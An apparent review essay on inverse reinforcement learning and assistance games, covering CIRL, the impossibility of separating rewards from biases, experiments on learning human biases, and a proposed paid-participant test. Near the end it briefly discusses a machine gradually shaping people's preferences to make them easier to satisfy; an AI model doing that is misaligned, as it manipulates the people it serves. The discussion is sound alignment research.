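*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Only the human knows the parameters $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Its own reward depends on $\theta$, so it gains by finding out what the human wants.

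In ordinary IRL, the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best way to teach a robot. In their example, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.52, a human acting alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot started out thinking every $\theta$ equally likely, it can infer only that $\theta$ is above 0.5. It estimates 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.04 but signal that the two are worth about the same. A robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

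People who know that a machine is learning from them therefore have a reason to depart from the behaviour that IRL algorithms assume. Russell also reports that, in this framework, a robot uncertain about a person's preferences has no incentive to stop that person from switching it off.

Assistance games are hard to solve. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), full planning is still too slow to run while a robot is helping someone. The paper gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For pairs who interact repeatedly, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best joint policy would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which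 most experts doubt.

Even a perfect solution would need a behavioural model, which somebody still has to supply.

### The same behaviour with opposite rewards

Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To recognise the move as a mistake, the machine has to know something about how people choose moves. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't learn this from behaviour alone.

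They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is the behavioural model that the person really follows. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. In the four-state world, at least three explanations fit a demonstrator who always goes left at A:

| Planner | Reward for going left | What a machine should do if it accepts this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | 1 | Go left |
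| Picks the worst action | −1 | Go right |
| Goes left whatever the reward | 0 | Anything, since all actions are equally good |

Observing someone in a second environment can expose potential shaping, but it can't show whether they always pick the best action under $R$ or the worst action under $-R$, because the choices are the same in every environment. Caution doesn't help much either, because whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. For example, a machine that tosses a coin to choose between two roads loses half of what is at stake on average.

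When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they argue that this preference doesn't pick out the right one:

1. Take a program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour. One more line, which applies the planner to the reward, turns it into a program for the policy. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
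2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into a useless explanation, such as "the reward is always zero, and the planner returns this policy".
3. The useless explanations are therefore within a few lines of the simplest one possible.
4. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is almost as simple, because it takes only one minus sign in the planner and another in the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated than useless ones. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both within and between cultures, which suggests that this information isn't in the behaviour. The conjecture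 is less certain than the four steps, but the steps are enough to show that simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite. The steps assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Someone could invent a language in which the right explanation had the shortest program, but only if they already knew the right explanation.

The problem is most serious when a machine is supposed to do better than the person it learned from. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). The "easy" problem is to find a reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do in every possible situation. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person would only allow the machine to imitate them.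 To improve on the person, the machine has to discard their mistakes, and better predictions don't identify those mistakes because they are part of the behaviour being predicted.

### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. They propose adding a few "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Ordinary IRL already relies on such an assumption, because it fixes the behavioural model in advance. People must make such assumptions too, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree in those judgments.

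The way a person reaches a decision can also provide information about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand and calling Bob's bet. She might want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or she might want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are opposites, but someone who could see how Alice made the decision might be able to tell them apart. They would have to know which parts of the process represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner, and this is hard to work out in a human brain.

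Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, known as resource rationality. A mistake is then more plausible when avoiding it would have taken a lot of thought. The learner can also give more weight to decisions people make after long deliberation. This approach would make it very implausible that a person consistently chooses the worst action. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and doubted that they would work in practice. They also objected that calling a bias optimal for the environment in which humans evolved would treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they aren't. A learner can avoid that objection by assuming only that thinking takes time and effort, but behaviour alone still can't show that the assumption is right.

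### Learning biases together with rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn the planner from data with some help. They assumed a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough by itself, because a demonstrator could plan in the worst possible way in all of them. One version of their method therefore also learned from tasks with known rewards. Another started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, and adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

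The tasks were random 14 by 14 gridworlds, each with seven squares that gave a positive or negative reward. There were 12 simulated demonstrators. One was optimal and five were biased: two discounted the future hyperbolically, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. The version with known rewards used 7,000 of them to learn the planner and 1,000 to infer unknown rewards.

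Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner in most of the comparison, and added one exact planner based on the assumption that the demonstrator was nearly optimal. They computed an optimal plan for each inferred reward and measured how much of the highest possible true reward that plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions after the walls moved.

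| Model of the demonstrator | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Actions predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network, learns from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
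| Network, learns without help | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes nearly optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

Among the neural networks, learning the planner with help worked better on average than assuming one. But for all six demonstrators without noise, the exact planner scored higher than either learned planner, even though its assumption was wrong for five of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that the errors a neural network introduces outweigh the benefit of learning the biases, but that depends on the demonstrator. The exact planner's score fell as low as 8.7% when the demonstrators were noisy, and its average across all demonstrators was well below those of the two learned planners. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done better, but Shah and colleagues didn't include one.

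The network that learned without help is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions better than any other method, but the reward it inferred was almost worthless.

Each of these demonstrators was a program that used the same planner for every task. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption behind both versions of their method.

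### No record of what people want

In the table, the exact planner earned 98.1% of the reward from the optimal demonstrator's goals but predicted only about a quarter of the demonstrator's actions. Several moves in a gridworld are often equally good, which makes accurate prediction hard for any method. Still, someone who saw only the predictions would have chosen the reward that earned 2.6%. Shah and colleagues could see the problem because they had set the rewards.

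Nobody can do this for a person's own values. Chan and colleagues considered asking people to demonstrate a task and also report their reward function. But deciding how far to trust the reports would require assumptions about the same biases the researchers were trying to study, and the experiment wouldn't reveal whether those assumptions were wrong.

Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), give examples of models that can predict behavior well with the wrong reward function. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error in how it represents the plan could bring it below 99%. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions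 that depend most on the reward, such as the one for day 100, though the researcher would need to know in advance which predictions those were.

One simulation applied IRL to a person who had nine days to write a paper. Finishing slightly earlier was slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would have started on the first day or never. The simulated person waited until the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumed noisily optimal behaviour assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned this a high probability, because people who discount this way put off things they care about.

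A learner can make similar errors when it is wrong about what a person believes. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew its opening hours may infer that they wanted a walk. Even minor mistakes like these can matter, given Skalse and Abate's results on misspecification.

### Whether values are a reward function

Even a correct model of human error would be useless if people had no reward function to recover. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what a person really wants "wasn't well defined." Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give more specific reasons for doubt.

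A reward function scores each step using only the current state and action, so it can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, which depends on what the person said earlier. A researcher can add past promises to the description of the state, but has to know in advance which parts of the past matter. Russell avoids this difficulty by defining preferences over complete futures instead of single steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such preferences are too flexible to infer. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, we could say that they prefer apples, or that they assign a value of one to exactly this sequence of purchases and zero to everything else.

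Using a reward function also assumes that any two outcomes are comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say which is better, yet not think they are equally good. If the two were equal, adding 100 euros to one option should settle the choice, but a person who can't compare them may still be undecided. A Boltzmann model could represent this indecision only as highly random choice, although the same person would reliably choose 200 euros over 100. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences had such gaps. They suggest giving each outcome several scores, or a range of values, instead of a single number.

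Their deeper objection is that a preference doesn't include the reasons behind it. Knowing that someone prefers one option doesn't show how they would judge a new one, just as a single number for route A doesn't show how a driver would respond to roadworks. Features can help, but values such as helpfulness are hard to reduce to measurable ones, because judging whether an action helped someone involves working out what they were trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where possible, and then acts.

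These objections don't rule out IRL for every purpose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that reward learning can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Drivers, for example, weigh tolls against travel time. Christiano also thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city.

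### A test with paid participants

Experimental economists have a way round the missing ground truth. They choose people's rewards for them, by paying participants in cash according to a set rule. For as long as the experiment lasts, anyone who mainly wants more money then has a known reward function. Economists call this method induced value. A test of IRL could use it as follows:

1. Participants play a delivery game on a screen. For each of them, the researchers draw a random tariff, which sets the pay for each type of parcel and the charges for tolls, delays and damage. The learner never sees the tariff.
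2. Participants make deliveries in several towns. The researchers design the towns so that tariffs which lead to the same routes in one town lead to different routes in another.
3. The learner infers each participant's tariff from their deliveries, and the researchers allow no further changes to it.
4. A program plans the best deliveries for the inferred tariff in new towns, and the researchers calculate what these deliveries would earn under the true tariff.

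The score should show how much the learner gained from watching the participant. Let $J$ be earnings under the true tariff, averaged over the new towns. A suitable score is

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the plan for the inferred tariff, $\pi^*$ is the best possible plan, and $\pi_0$ is the best plan for someone who knows only how the researchers draw the tariffs. This last plan represents the prior. Suppose the best plan earns 10 euros, the prior's plan earns 6, a cloned policy earns 7 and the plan for the inferred tariff earns 9. Cloning then scores 0.25 and IRL scores 0.75. A negative score would mean that the researchers should have ignored the demonstrations.

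IRL should also do better than simply asking people. A participant with a printed tariff could read it out and get a perfect score, so participants could instead learn their tariff through practice rounds that show only their total pay. They would then be more like people who know what they like but can't express it in numbers. Some would misjudge the tariff, and IRL could at best recover what they believed it to be. A second group with printed tariffs would show how much of the error came from these mistakes.

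The learner also needs a behavioural model. It could learn how people plan from some participants whose tariffs it can see, as in Shah and colleagues' version with known rewards, and then apply what it learned to others. Doubling all the payments in some rounds would test both the model and the method. Participants might play more carefully, but the inferred tariff should keep the same proportions. If it doesn't, boredom or effort may matter to participants as much as the money, or the behavioural model may be wrong.

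Finally, some participants should know that a machine is learning from them and earn more if it does well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis predicts that these participants would teach, for example by detouring to a parcel they would normally leave. A learner that mistook teaching for ordinary behaviour could do worse with them than with participants who acted alone.

### The nearest existing studies

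In the closest experiment so far, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the player could see the plan of the house, and there were more than $10^{400}$ possible plans. Each correct change to a block earned a point, and each wrong one lost a point.

The method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the player's next actions and the reward, and uses these predictions to search for helpful actions. A simulated player working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 block changes. With the assistant, the pair completed 80% and the player made 158 changes. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero, and rated it nearly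 as helpful as an expert human assistant.

This is good evidence that a machine can infer a complicated hidden goal from real people well enough to help them. But the assistant already knew that the player wanted to match a plan, and it knew how many points each block was worth. It didn't have to work out how someone weighs one aim against another, which is what distinguishes values from a building plan. It also helped with the same house it had watched the player build, so the experiment didn't test whether the inferred goal would transfer.

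Theory can help with choosing the towns. Researchers could use Rolland and colleagues' rank test to check a set of towns in advance, and Villin and colleagues' method to choose the next town for each participant. The learner could also take part in the game. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) shows that a learner cooperating with a partner who knows the reward can learn it efficiently when the learner's behaviour strongly affects the results of the partner's actions. In the delivery game, for example, the learner might control the traffic lights.

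| Part of the test | Nearest study | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People pursuing a goal that the learner can't see | Laidlaw and colleagues | Trade-offs between several aims |
| Towns that separate candidate tariffs | Villin and colleagues; Kleine Büning and colleagues | Demonstrators who don't fit the assumed model |
| Learning how people plan from known tariffs | Shah and colleagues | People, whose biases may vary between tasks |
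| Scoring in new towns | Gui and Doshi; Diwan and colleagues | Human demonstrators instead of trained robots |
| Comparison with cloning | Villin and colleagues | Clones of people, tested in new environments |
| Comparison with the prior | Chan and colleagues | Real biases, in an unknown mixture |
| Comparison with asking | Human comparisons in RLHF | A known reward to check them against |

Each part of this test has been done before, so it needs no new technology. Hong and colleagues also knew where each of their ten players was trying to land in a lunar landing game, but their learner observed only a model trained to imitate them.

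The payments wouldn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because using them relies on the normative assumption that participants want more money, which is safe in this case. To apply the result to people's own values, researchers would also have to assume that people pursue those values in the same way as they pursue payment.

### What a successful test would leave open

A delivery game might last an hour, while people spend years on careers, friendships and children. Steinhardt and Evans point out that long plans are hard to study even with huge amounts of data. Most records cover many people for short periods, so two people who act differently may have different goals or may be at different stages of the same plan. Some internet companies can follow one person for years, but only online. They might see a student read course notes every evening but never see the exam or job the reading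 was for. Researchers could extend the delivery game over several months, but they couldn't pay someone according to a known tariff for a whole lifetime.

Each participant in the test has their own learner and therefore no reason to deceive it, but this changes when a machine serves several people. Suppose two housemates want the heating at 21 and 17 degrees, and a robot watches how each sets the thermostat when alone and then chooses the average, 19. The first housemate can get 21 degrees by setting the thermostat to 25 whenever the robot is learning. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study games of this kind, in which people first demonstrate their preferences and the robot then maximises the sum of their rewards. The housemate has to put up with some uncomfortably hot days to mislead the robot, and Fickinger and colleagues examine how far such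 drawbacks discourage people from doing it. An experiment could measure this by giving two participants different tariffs and a shared robot. It couldn't settle how a machine should compare one person's gain with another's loss, or whether it should count a wish to harm someone. Russell lists both as open questions.

Induced value also can't test whether a learner can recover values that people endorse but don't act on. If a participant takes a bad route, the researchers can calculate how much money the participant lost and call the choice a mistake. They have no such measure for a smoker who wants to quit but keeps smoking. One learner could infer that the smoker values cigarettes more than health, and another that the smoker values health but gives in to temptation, and both could predict every cigarette. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would associate the smoker's preferences with what the smoker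 would do if more thoughtful, reflective and informed, but nobody can observe that behaviour.

What people endorse can also change, and a machine can influence how. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve a person as they are then or as they will be in 2035, and warns that it might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with such systems, so satisfying the preferences they express is not enough to show that a system respects their choices. The delivery game rules out this influence because the researchers fix the tariff before the learner sees any deliveries.
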